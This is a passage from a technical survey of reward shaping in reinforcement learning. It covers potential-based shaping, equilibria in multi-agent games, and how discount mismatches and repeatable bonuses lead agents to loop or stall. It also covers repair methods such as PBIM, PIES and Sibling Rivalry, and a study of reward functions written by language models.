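With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent results to this setting by showing that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Lu and colleagues proved the same result with a different method, allowed each agent its own private potential, and showed that no other form of shaping preserves the equilibria in every game.

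However, a game can have many equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a coordination game. The first agent decides whether the pair takes a safe payoff of 5 or tries for more. If they try, both receive 10 when they choose the same action and −10 when they choose different ones. Choosing different actions is never an equilibrium, since the first agent could do better by taking the safe payoff.

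Without shaping, the agents learned to earn the payoff of 10 in less than a tenth of the runs. They did so more often with random shaping, because it changed how they explored. In one version, the state with the payoff of −10 always had a potential between 35 and 50, while the others had potentials between 0 and 15. The agents still never settled on the −10 state.

Grześ used nearly the same game, with a safe payoff of 9, to show that a terminal potential can create a new equilibrium. The episode ends after two moves, and the state with the payoff of −10 has a large potential M, while all others have zero. Entering that state is worth −10 + γM to each agent, so if M is above 20/γ, both prefer it to the payoff of 10. When the agents choose different actions, neither then has a reason to change its own. The earlier experiment avoided this problem because its episodes averaged 30 action choices.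 The agents usually left the bad state for another round, and leaving it cancelled the reward added on entry.

An internal reward can create an equilibrium in the same way. When two PMRL agents each settle on the goal nearest to the other agent, each could earn a higher external return at its own nearer goal, so their choices are not an equilibrium of the original task. They become one if each agent's internal reward at its farther goal is high enough.

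### When the discount factors do not match

The γ in the shaping reward has to be the one the agent uses to discount its rewards. If the designer uses a different value, γ′, the shaping reward becomes

γ′Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) = [γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(next state)

The part in brackets is correct shaping and cancels as before. The rest adds a reward or penalty on every step, which does not cancel.

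The most common mismatch is leaving out the discount factor, which amounts to setting γ′ to 1. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that people sometimes do this in practice. The added reward is then Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which is correct for an agent that doesn't discount but gives an agent with γ = 0.9 an extra tenth of the next state's potential on every step.

In the corridor, where the potential is minus the distance to D and zero at both goals, this acts as a penalty for being far from D. Leaving aside the constant that both routes share, N's return falls to 6.87 and D's to 5.66, so N's lead shrinks from 1.54 to 1.21. If the designer makes all the potentials five times as large, N's return is 1.95 and D's is 2.04, so the agent goes to D. With correct shaping, the size of the potentials would not affect the agent's choice.

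Positive potentials cause a different problem. Suppose γ′ is 1 and every ordinary cell has the same potential C, while the goals have zero. The agent then receives an extra 0.1C for every step that doesn't enter a goal. If it never enters one, these rewards add up to C, so it prefers to wander forever when C is above 10.

A mismatch can also appear when a designer changes the agent's γ but not the γ in the shaping reward. Suppose the designer raises the agent's γ to 0.99 to make distant goals more attractive, but the shaping reward still uses 0.9. The extra term is now −0.09 times the next state's potential. Since the potentials are again minus the distance to D, this term rewards the agent for being far from D. Moving back and forth between the two cells closest to N earns −0.3 in one direction and 1.6 in the other. Repeated forever, this is worth more than 60, far more than either goal,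 so the agent avoids both goals and never finishes.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the shaping rewards written by language models contain no discount correction, and some include penalties for making no progress, so the paper does not claim policy invariance for them. It also warns that even a one-time bonus may change which route the agent prefers, and that a bonus on every step can encourage the agent to put off finishing.

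## Which bonuses pull an agent away from its goal, and can they be repaired?

Most bonuses that designers use are not potential-based. A robot gets a little reward for moving forward or for seeing something new, and nobody checks whether the amounts cancel. This is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when the agent can earn more by collecting the bonus than by finishing the task.

### Progress that an agent can repeat

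In the best-known case, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. A loop like this yields a net reward whenever the agent gains more by approaching the goal than it loses by riding away.

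The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the agent gets a bonus b for every step to the right and loses nothing for a step to the left. If b is above 0.38, D becomes the better goal from the start, which may be what the designer wanted. But once the agent is next to D, it can also step back and forth, earning b on every second step. This is worth 0.9b/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74b, while entering D is worth 10 + b, so pacing is better if b is above 2.68. So the agent enters D if the bonus is 2 but paces beside it forever if the bonus is 3.

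Subtracting b from the agent's reward for every step to the left stops the pacing, but the bonus still distorts which goal the agent chooses. The agent now switches from N to D once b exceeds 0.23.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a larger version in a 20×20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The goal gave a reward of 1, and the agent also got a bonus of 1 for every step right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Alternating between right and left was worth about 50 at their discount factor of 0.99. Over 100 episodes, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as it discovered this cycle.

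A similar bonus did much less damage in their second task, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The agent got a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. By the end of training, it balanced the pole for an average of 9,511 steps out of 10,000, compared with 5,115 for an agent without the bonus. Repeating the same movements is fine in this task because the agent only has to keep the pole balanced. But an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would get no bonus, so the ideal behaviour no longer earns the most reward.

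### Bonuses for every step

A bonus can keep an agent from finishing even if it doesn't reward progress. Suppose the corridor's starting cell has a dispenser that gives the agent a bonus b on every step it waits there. Waiting forever is worth b/(1 − γ), which is 10b at γ = 0.9. Walking to D is worth 6.56, so the agent prefers the dispenser to D if b is above 0.656. A bonus of 0.66 is enough, although D's reward is 15 times as large. The agent prefers the dispenser to N as well if b is above 0.81.

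These thresholds fall as γ rises. At γ = 0.99, waiting at the dispenser is worth 100b and D is worth 9.61, so a bonus of 0.1 makes waiting worth more than D. A designer who raises γ to favour distant goals must therefore be more careful about small bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly.

A penalty on every step makes the agent hurry. But in a task that never ends, a constant penalty does not change which policy is best, because it lowers the value of every policy equally, as Wu, Kang and Yin note in *IncentRL* (2026).

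### Longer routes and one-time milestones

In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018), agents learned to find their way around London, Paris and New York from Street View photographs. An agent moved between panoramas about 10 metres apart, and it reached a goal by coming within 100 metres of it. Because goals could be kilometres away, the researchers added early rewards for the stretch between 200 and 100 metres:

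early reward = goal reward × (200 − distance in metres)/100

The agent could collect an early reward only once at each panorama, and only while it was getting closer to the goal. These rules stopped it from circling the goal to collect more rewards, but Mirowski and colleagues note that it could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path.

The formula gives an agent more early reward for taking a less direct route to the goal. On a street that leads straight there, the agent passes nine panoramas between 200 and 100 metres from the goal, and their early rewards add up to 4.5 times the goal reward before discounting. If the street runs at an angle, so that every 10 metres of walking brings the agent only 5 metres closer, it passes 19 panoramas and collects 9.5 times the goal reward. The training program also capped each reward at 1, which changes these totals, but a route with more panoramas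 still yields more reward. The researchers scored their agents only on the rewards at the goals, so detours could not inflate the results.

If the agent can collect a milestone bonus only once per episode, it has no reason to cycle back for it, but the bonus can still change its route. Suppose D gives a reward of 20, which makes it the best goal from the start, with a value of 13.12. If the cell to the left of the start holds a one-time bonus of 3, the agent does better by collecting the bonus before heading to D, since 3 + 0.81 × 13.12 = 13.63.

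A milestone can also change the goal. In the original corridor, with a reward of 10 at both ends, a one-time bonus above 1.71 placed two cells to the right of the start makes D better than N. The agent also needs to know whether it has already collected the bonus. Otherwise the reward for the same step varies for no reason the agent can observe.

### Novelty bonuses

Novelty bonuses are supposed to fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings, but some never do. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) describe the "noisy TV" problem in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may stay in front of a screen showing random images, because it can never learn to predict them.

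Other novelty bonuses reset at the start of every episode. Suppose the corridor agent gets a bonus of 2 for each ordinary cell it enters for the first time in an episode. The route to N has two such cells and the route to D has four, so N is now worth 11.9 and D is worth 13.44. The agent goes to D, and more training will not change that, because every cell counts as new again in the next episode.

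The effect of a bonus depends heavily on its weight. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested random network distillation, a common novelty bonus that rewards the agent for its errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. These errors are largest in unfamiliar states. In the test task, DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. On a 5×5 grid, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without the bonus, 100% with a bonus weight of 0.01, 15% with 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. On an 8×8 grid, agents succeeded only 2.3% of the time without the bonus, and the rate was at or below 1% with every weight tested, including 0.01.

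### Learning a potential for any bonus

One way to repair a bonus is to find a potential that produces it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the agent should learn this potential during training. It keeps a second table, Φ, with an entry for every state and action, and updates it much like its Q-values, but with the sign of the bonus reversed. The shaping reward is then

F = γΦ(next state, next action) − Φ(current state, current action)

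For an intended bonus B, the second table settles where Φ(s, a) = −B + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging this gives F = B, so the agent receives the intended bonus as a difference between potentials. In the 20×20 grid, the bonus that had trapped the earlier agent now sped up learning. In the pole task, the average rose from 9,511 steps to 9,982.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy stays the same if the second table starts at zero. But if the added reward F settles at the bonus B on average, the agent is training on the original reward plus B, and the best policy for that task may be wrong for the original one.

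*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error in the proof. Shaping lowers each Q-value by the current value of Φ(s, a), but the proof used its starting value. An ordinary potential lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, whereas this one lowers them by different amounts, so it can change which action looks best.

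In a 2×2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for every move away from it, agents that used the 2015 method did not converge on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The original tests did not reveal this problem because they used only helpful advice.

A simple correction for the error is to add the current Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent compares actions. Corrected agents found the best route despite the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. A positive bonus pushes Φ down during training, so the agent adds back a more negative value than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This makes the recommended actions look worse than they are.

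### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a method that leaves the reward alone, which they call policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and learns Φ separately from the advice. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner. Bad advice can delay it, but with enough further training it still converges on the optimal policy.

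In the 2×2 grid, PIES found the best route with both good and bad advice. It also learned faster than an unshaped agent in the 20×20 grid and the pole task, where the advice was good. But the researchers tried several values of C and reported the best one for each case, which in the 2×2 grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way.

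Forbes and colleagues object that PIES preserves the optimal policy only by withholding the advice for part of training. This matters most when the goal is hard to find. If the agent still hasn't reached D when ξ becomes zero, it has to keep searching with only what it has learned so far.

### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method from Forbes and colleagues, keeps the bonus throughout training but cancels it at the end of each episode. On the last step, the program subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected, scaled up to offset discounting.

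In the corridor with a bonus of 2 for each new cell, the agent collects four bonuses on the way to D, with a discounted sum of 6.88. The last step has a weight of 0.9⁴, so the program subtracts 6.88/0.9⁴ = 10.48 at that step. On the way to N, the discounted sum is 3.8 and the program subtracts 4.69. D is again worth 6.56 and N is worth 8.1, so the agent goes to N.

PBIM works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Halfway through an episode, the bonuses the agent has already collected will be deducted whatever it does next. Any further bonuses will cancel in the same way, so only the task reward can make one action better than another. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a large effect, does not.

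The charge can make the reward for reaching a goal negative. In the example, stepping into D, which is a goal, gives the agent 10 − 10.48 = −0.48. The charge also grows with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode becomes a charge of about 615 on the last step.

Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before the agent receives it, so that the bonuses and the final charge both average about zero. They compared the methods in the 8×8 version of DoorKey, with a bonus of α/n for a cell the agent had visited n times in that episode. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. The limit was 640, so a figure near 635 means the agent almost never reached the goal.

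| | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Normalised PBIM | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

In the two harder settings, the ordinary bonus helped the agent find the goal, but the agent's route was about ten steps longer than necessary. Normalised PBIM also helped the agent find the goal, and it removed most of the extra steps. With the largest bonus, it also converged after 1.3 million training steps instead of 6.1 million. PBIM without normalisation failed in both settings, even though it has the same theoretical guarantee.

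In the easiest setting, the ordinary bonus was fastest, taking 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million for normalised PBIM. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in simple tasks an agent can learn that the bonuses are worthless before they help it find the goal.

The results were similar in a small grid where the agent has to walk along a cliff. Agents with random network distillation or unnormalised PBIM did not reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM earned as much as agents without a bonus. On a longer cliff of 50 cells, no method produced a reliable policy in the time available, though normalised PBIM earned significantly more than no bonus.

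### Later conversions

According to Bahrpeyma, the same group has since developed two more general methods. Generalized Reward Matching lets the program take back each bonus at any point after the agent receives it, as long as it takes back the full amount by the end of the episode. In the corridor, it could give the agent 2 for entering a new cell and subtract 2/0.9 = 2.22 on the next step. This avoids a single large deduction, but the agent also learns sooner that the bonus has no lasting value.

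The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts bonuses instead of taking them back. The agent estimates the value of the task reward and of the bonus separately. At each step, the program changes the bonus just enough to keep the best actions for the task ranked equally at the top and all other actions below them. The method also works in tasks that never end. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, whereas the earlier conversions did no better than the unshaped agent. But its guarantee assumes that training converges to a stable policy, and in practice the quality of the adjustments depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

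Lidayan and colleagues instead define the potential over what the agent has learned so far. A simple example is the number of cells the agent has ever visited. This potential depends on the agent's whole history, so finding a new cell in the first episode increases it, but returning to that cell later does not.

They prove two results. The first concerns an agent that faces a task drawn from a known range and has to balance exploring it against earning rewards. Shaping preserves the best possible way of learning for every such problem only if it comes from a potential of this kind. The second is that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the shaped policy's return eventually comes within any chosen distance of the optimal return if the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit. The count of visited cells meets both conditions, because it can only rise and the corridor has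 nine cells. This guarantee is weaker than policy invariance because the bonus can still distort the agent's behaviour early in training.

### Keeping the bonus small

A designer can also keep the bonus unchanged and limit the damage. Wu and colleagues analyse a penalty for outcomes that differ from those the designer prefers. If the penalty is at most C per step and has weight β, the total penalty can't exceed βC/(1 − γ). The agent can avoid at most this much penalty by abandoning the best policy for the task, so it will give up at most this much task reward.

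The same argument works for a bonus. If the corridor agent gets a bonus of at most 0.15 per step, its total bonus can't exceed 1.5. N is worth 1.54 more than D from the start, so no bonus of that size can make the agent go to D, wherever the designer puts it.

Wu and colleagues also show that the optimal policy stays the same if the limit is below the smallest action gap in the task. The result requires a single best action in every state, which the corridor lacks because of the tie in the cell to the right of the start.

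The limit is often too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues tested their method in the 8×8 version of DoorKey with a penalty that rose from 2.76 at the goal towards 6.91 far from it. With a weight of 0.01, agents succeeded 98% of the time after two million steps, compared with 90.5% without the penalty. At γ = 0.99, the theorem's limit on the loss would be 6.9 in a task where the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the guarantee does not explain the good result.

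The result is also weak evidence for the method because each average comes from only three runs. The penalty never falls to zero, so part of the improvement could come simply from penalizing every step. Wu and colleagues plan to test this with a constant penalty as one of the controls. During their search for a good shaping weight, the average weight fell from 0.106 to 0.017 over four rounds, which suggests that less shaping was better in this task.

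### Guarantees in real training programs

Most of the proofs are about the task rather than the program that learns it. In the August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma ranks methods by the strongest guarantee that still holds. PBIM and ADOPS are in the top class because they preserve the optimal policy exactly under their own conditions. PIES is one class lower because it recovers the optimal policy only after the advice has faded. The 2015 method has dropped to the lowest class, with ordinary novelty bonuses. Bahrpeyma warns that even a method in the top class may not be safe with a neural network that learns from stored experiences (a replay buffer).

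A novelty bonus stored in the buffer can be out of date, because the state may have become familiar since the agent first visited it. PBIM has a further problem. The amount it subtracts at the end of an episode depends on the whole episode, but the buffer usually supplies single steps in random order. An agent that sees only the step into D can't tell how many bonuses the subtraction is meant to cancel.

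Reward normalisation can break a guarantee too. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary. This is harmless if the divisor stays fixed, but the estimate changes during training. Suppose the agent enters a cell with a potential of −4 when the divisor is 2 and leaves when it is 4. Entering adds 0.9 × (−4)/2 = −1.8, and leaving adds only 0.9 × 4/4 = 0.9. These two terms should cancel, but they leave the agent with a net loss of 0.9.

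Some programs also clip rewards, which means limiting them to a fixed range. If the program clips each reward to between −1 and 1 in the PBIM example, the three steps to N give a reward of 1 each, for a return of 2.71. The first four steps to D also give 1 each and the last gives −0.48, for a return of 3.12. The agent therefore goes to D, even though PBIM had removed the distortion before clipping. A designer who relies on one of these guarantees has to check what happens to the reward after the shaping code runs.

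### Rewards written by language models

Designers now often ask a language model to write the shaping reward. Eureka, a system from 2024, has a model write hundreds of candidate reward programs and tests them in simulation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* looked at why such programs go wrong. In its main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python reward function from a task description, and a separate agent trained on it.

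The most damaging failure was "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function the model wrote for the 8×8 version of DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. As with the bicycle reward, the agent went in circles, and it reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step is worth up to 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

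The other common failure was misreading the interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. Occasionally, the bonuses were too small to make a difference.

The study also had the model revise its functions. After a short training run, the program reported the results and warned the model about likely faults. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, for instance, the program warned that the agent might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. The table shows the average success rates over ten runs in four of the tasks:

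| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The 58.3% for DoorKey averages very different results. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so some functions worked almost every time and others almost never. Revision helped most in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the task has clear intermediate steps such as picking up a key. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping at all.

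Much of the improvement seems to have come from including warnings about common faults in the model's input, rather than from diagnosing the fault in a particular function. In KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5% when the model received the training results without warnings. It rose to 70.7% when the input also included a fixed list of faults to avoid. Warnings based on the fault diagnosed in the particular function brought it to 86.7%, but the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

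In a stricter comparison, the model received the list and a full description of the interface from the beginning, and every function then used the interface correctly. The comparison covered Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks each. The effect of revision varied, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The warnings can also be wrong. In a smaller test with three runs per setting, removing the warning about collected bonuses raised the success rate in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. An agent that earns many bonuses but rarely finishes may be stuck in a cycle, or it may have learned the first half of the task and need more time for the rest. A short training run isn't always enough to distinguish the two. In another three-run test, lengthening the trial run from 500 to 800 episodes raised the success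 rate in KeyCorridor from 40% to 100%.

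## How can shaping help an agent find a distant goal that is already the best one?

Suppose again that the distant goal, D, gives a reward of 20 and the near goal, N, gives 10. D is already the best goal, but an agent that found N first may go to N every time.

### Settling for the first goal

Suppose an agent's Q-values all start at zero, and it always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, breaking ties at random. In the first episode it wanders until it enters a goal, which is N with a probability of 5/8. The Q-value for going left from the cell beside N is then positive, so in the second episode the agent only has to wander into that cell to end up at N again. The probability of that is 5/7, and in the third episode the probability of ending at N rises to 5/6. If all three episodes end at N, the reward has spread back to the start, and the agent goes left from there in every later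 episode. Multiplying the three probabilities shows that about 37% of such agents never reach D.

If 10% of the agent's moves are random, it will eventually reach D, but this could take millions of episodes. Once going left has the highest Q-value in every cell, the agent steps right only 5% of the time, so it reaches D before N in about one episode in 2.5 million.

A longer corridor makes the problem worse from the beginning. If D were 50 steps from the start, a random walk would end there in only 3 of 53 episodes, and 89% of agents would visit N three times before they found D. D would still be the better goal at γ = 0.99, with a value of 12.2 compared with 9.8 for N.

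Potential-based shaping can solve the problem in the short corridor. If the potential is again minus the distance to D, and zero at both goals, then with γ = 0.9 the agent gets a reward for stepping to the right from the start and a penalty for stepping to the left. A single step in either direction is enough to give "right" the higher Q-value. The agent now reaches D in its first episode with probability 7/8, and otherwise in its second.

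### When the route first leads away

Distance to the goal is a good hint only if getting closer is always progress. Suppose the agent is in one of two parallel lanes with a wall between them. The lanes join six cells away, and the goal is directly across the wall from the start, two cells away in a straight line. The route to it takes 14 steps, and the first six lead away from the goal.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied a common reward for such tasks. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1, and any other attempt earns minus its final distance from the goal. Reaching the goal earns the most, but an attempt that ends at the far end of the lane earns −6.3, less than the −2 for ending at the start, even though it is much closer to success. An agent that improves its policy through small changes therefore learns to stay at the start. This is a *local optimum*,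 a policy that earns more than any slight variation of itself but less than the best policy.

Walking distance, the length of the shortest path to the goal, would be a better measure. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* cites experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) in which a reward for reducing walking distance worked better in mazes than one for reducing the simple distance. However, a designer needs a map to calculate walking distance.

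Local optima also occur without walls. In another task from Trott and colleagues, the agent moves around a 13×13 grid and switches cells on or off to copy a pattern. The distance is the number of wrong cells. Early in training, the agent switches cells more or less at random, which usually adds an error, so it learns not to switch any.

### Making two attempts compete

Trott and colleagues' solution, Sibling Rivalry, gives the agent a place to avoid as well as a goal. This *anti-goal* changes the reward for a failed attempt to

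min(0, distance to the anti-goal − distance to the goal)

A designer who chooses the anti-goal by hand has to know where agents get stuck. Sibling Rivalry avoids this by having the agent make two attempts from the same start with the same policy, and using each attempt's final position as the anti-goal for the other. If the policy has settled in a dead end, at least one attempt will probably end there, and the other gets more reward for ending somewhere else.

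In the two lanes, suppose one attempt ends at the start. The rewards for the other attempt depend on where it ends:

| End of the other attempt | Distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2 | −2 |
| One cell along the first lane | −2.24 | −1.24 |
| Four cells along | −4.47 | −0.47 |
| Far end of the first lane | −6.32 | −0.32 |
| Far end of the second lane | −6 | 0 |
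| At the goal | 1 | 1 |

The distance reward falls along the first lane, whereas the Sibling Rivalry reward rises.

Of the two attempts, the one that ended closer to the goal is more likely to be in a dead end. The agent learns from that attempt only if it reached the goal or ended within a set distance, ε, of the other attempt, which the agent always learns from. As the policy improves and both attempts reach the goal, both earn a reward of 1 and the extra reward disappears.

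Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in a 10×10 maze whose walls the agent could not see. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. With the distance reward, the agent got stuck in the same corridor in all five runs and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in all five. It reached the goal in one run with a curiosity bonus and in one with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as the goal.

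In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Sibling Rivalry again found the goal in every run. Curiosity found it in two of five runs and hindsight experience replay in three, though those three never became reliable. Hindsight experience replay learned the pattern-copying task quickly, so Sibling Rivalry was not the only method that could escape that trap. The researchers also had an agent build structures in Minecraft. With the distance reward, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes, while with Sibling Rivalry it learned to complete many structures exactly. They did not compare other methods in detail there.

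If ε is too small, the agent discards too many of its better attempts and makes slow progress. If it is too large, the agent gets stuck just as it does with the plain distance reward. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every position looks worse than the dead end, only a narrow range of ε worked.

In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) object that anti-goals can create new local optima, and that adding more of them does not guarantee a solution. This is a good objection to fixed anti-goals, and one that Trott and colleagues also make. It is weaker against Sibling Rivalry, whose anti-goals move whenever the policy changes.

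Trott and colleagues describe the method as preserving the optimal policies, since success earns 1 and failure never earns more than 0. This holds if the agent can succeed every time. If even the best policy sometimes fails, the penalties for failing also affect which policy is best. For example, the agent would prefer a route that succeeds 85% of the time and earns 0 for each failure, averaging 0.85, to one that succeeds 90% of the time and earns −1 for each failure, averaging 0.8.

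### Learning the shaping with a second agent

Sibling Rivalry needs a designer to specify the goal and a way to measure distance to it. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROSA, in which a second learning agent does the shaping. This agent, the Shaper, decides where to add rewards to the experience of the Controller, the agent that acts in the environment.

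In each state, the Shaper first decides whether to switch the shaping on. If it does, it picks a number for the current state and one for the next, and the Controller receives

F = γ × (next number) − (current number)

The Shaper receives the same reward as the Controller, plus a bonus when the Controller enters a rarely visited state. The Shaper also receives a fixed penalty each time it switches the shaping on, so it learns to switch it on only where it is useful.

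One test maze closely resembles the corridor. It has an easily reached goal with a reward of 0.5 and a harder one with a reward of 1. At first the Controller mostly went to the easy goal. Later in training, it reached that goal less often and the better one more often. A map of the added rewards shows them along the path to the better goal.

Mguni and colleagues also tested ROSA with parts removed. Without the switch, the Shaper had to choose a number in every state, and the Controller needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5 in this maze. Without the bonus for rare states, ROSA still did better than PPO alone in a 25×25 grid. ROSA worked well only within a limited range of switching costs, so this setting needed tuning. On harder benchmarks, ROSA clearly beat the best competing method in a pole-balancing task with few rewards and in the Atari game *Gravitar*, and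 roughly matched the best competitor in *Solaris* and *Super Mario*.

Mguni and colleagues prove that ROSA preserves the optimal policy, provided the Shaper's number is zero whenever the shaping switches on or off. The numbers then cancel like potentials. For example, suppose the shaping is on from the corridor's start to the third cell on the right, with the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 0. The agent earns 1.8, 1.6 and −4 for the three steps, which add up to zero after discounting. If the shaping stopped one cell earlier, with the number still at 4, the agent would keep 3.24 for going right. In the original corridor, where both goals give 10 and N leads by only 1.54, that would make the agent go right.

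The published program does not clearly meet the conditions of the proof. Its pseudocode has no step that sets the numbers to zero when the shaping switches on or off. Even with that step, the numbers would not cancel exactly, because the listed settings use a discount factor of 0.95 in the shaping reward but 0.99 for the Controller. The program also rescales and clips the rewards. The maze result does not show whether these differences matter, because the shaping pushed the Controller towards the goal that was already better, and a change in the optimal policy that favoured the same goal would have looked identical.

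### A valid potential that does not help

Even when the potentials cancel exactly, shaping may not make the agent learn faster. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the external reward for ordinary steps.

Let every Q-value start at Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, its entry rises if

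r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if the left side is smaller. For the shaping to guide the agent, steps towards the goal should meet this condition and steps away from it should not. With Q₀ = 0, the short corridor passes this test, since a step right from the start earns 1.4 and a step left earns −0.4. With Q₀ = −10, the right-hand side is −1, so both steps raise their entries. If the agent happens to go left first, that entry rises from −10 to −9.94 at a learning rate of 0.1, while the entry for going right is still −10. The agent keeps going left and ends up at N, although the shaping reward for each of its first two steps was negative.

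The remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

shift = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

Here r is the usual reward for an ordinary step. In the example, the shift is 10, which lowers the shaping reward for every ordinary step by 1. A step left now earns −1.4 and a step right earns 0.4, so only the entry for going right rises. Wiewiora showed that a potential works like a starting Q-value, so the shift in effect cancels an unhelpful starting table. The shift doesn't change the ranking of the goals as long as their potentials stay at zero.

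Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25×25 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and starting Q-values of −1, 0 or 1. In each case, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift. Even a perfect potential, equal to the true value of each state, was not enough by itself. Agents with this potential and starting Q-values of −1 or 1 still had not learned the route after 100,000 steps.

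The shift has a side effect if every step costs 1. At γ = 0.95, it lowers the potentials by about 20, so any step into a terminal state, where the potential is zero, earns about 20 extra. This includes the state the agent is in when time runs out. In the grid with step costs, some runs learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

The sign of the shift also mattered for agents with neural networks, whose starting Q-values a designer can't easily set. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, each step gives a reward of -1. Agents did best when the shift raised the shaping reward by 1, cancelling this penalty. They also solved the task reliably with no shift, but failed with every other shift tested. In the pole-balancing task, where each step gives a reward of 1, shifts that raised the shaping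 reward ruined performance, and the others made learning faster than it was without shaping.

A constant shift can't fix every potential. For example, minus the distance to D is a poor potential when D is 50 steps away and γ is 0.9. A step towards D earns a shaping reward of 5.9 and a step away earns 4.1, so both look good to an agent whose Q-values start at zero. At this γ, a step away earns a positive shaping reward anywhere more than nine steps from D.

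Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal. If the potential is positive and grows by a factor of more than 1/γ with each step closer, every step towards the goal earns a positive shaping reward and every step away earns a negative one. The potential beside the goal should also be smaller than the goal's reward, or the last step will look like a loss at first. Suppose D gives a reward of 20, the cell beside it has a potential of 18, and the potential grows by 12% per step. Fifty steps away, a step towards D earns a shaping reward of only 0.0006. An agent with a Q-table can learn from such a small reward, but a neural network's estimation errors could easily hide it.

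### Potentials from learned distances

In large environments, the agent has to learn the distances before it can use them in a potential. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to place states on a map where the distance between two states approximates the smallest number of actions needed to get from one to the other. If a recorded run took 12 steps from one state to another, the true distance can't be more than 12. The training penalises distances that exceed these limits and otherwise keeps them as close to the recorded ones as possible.

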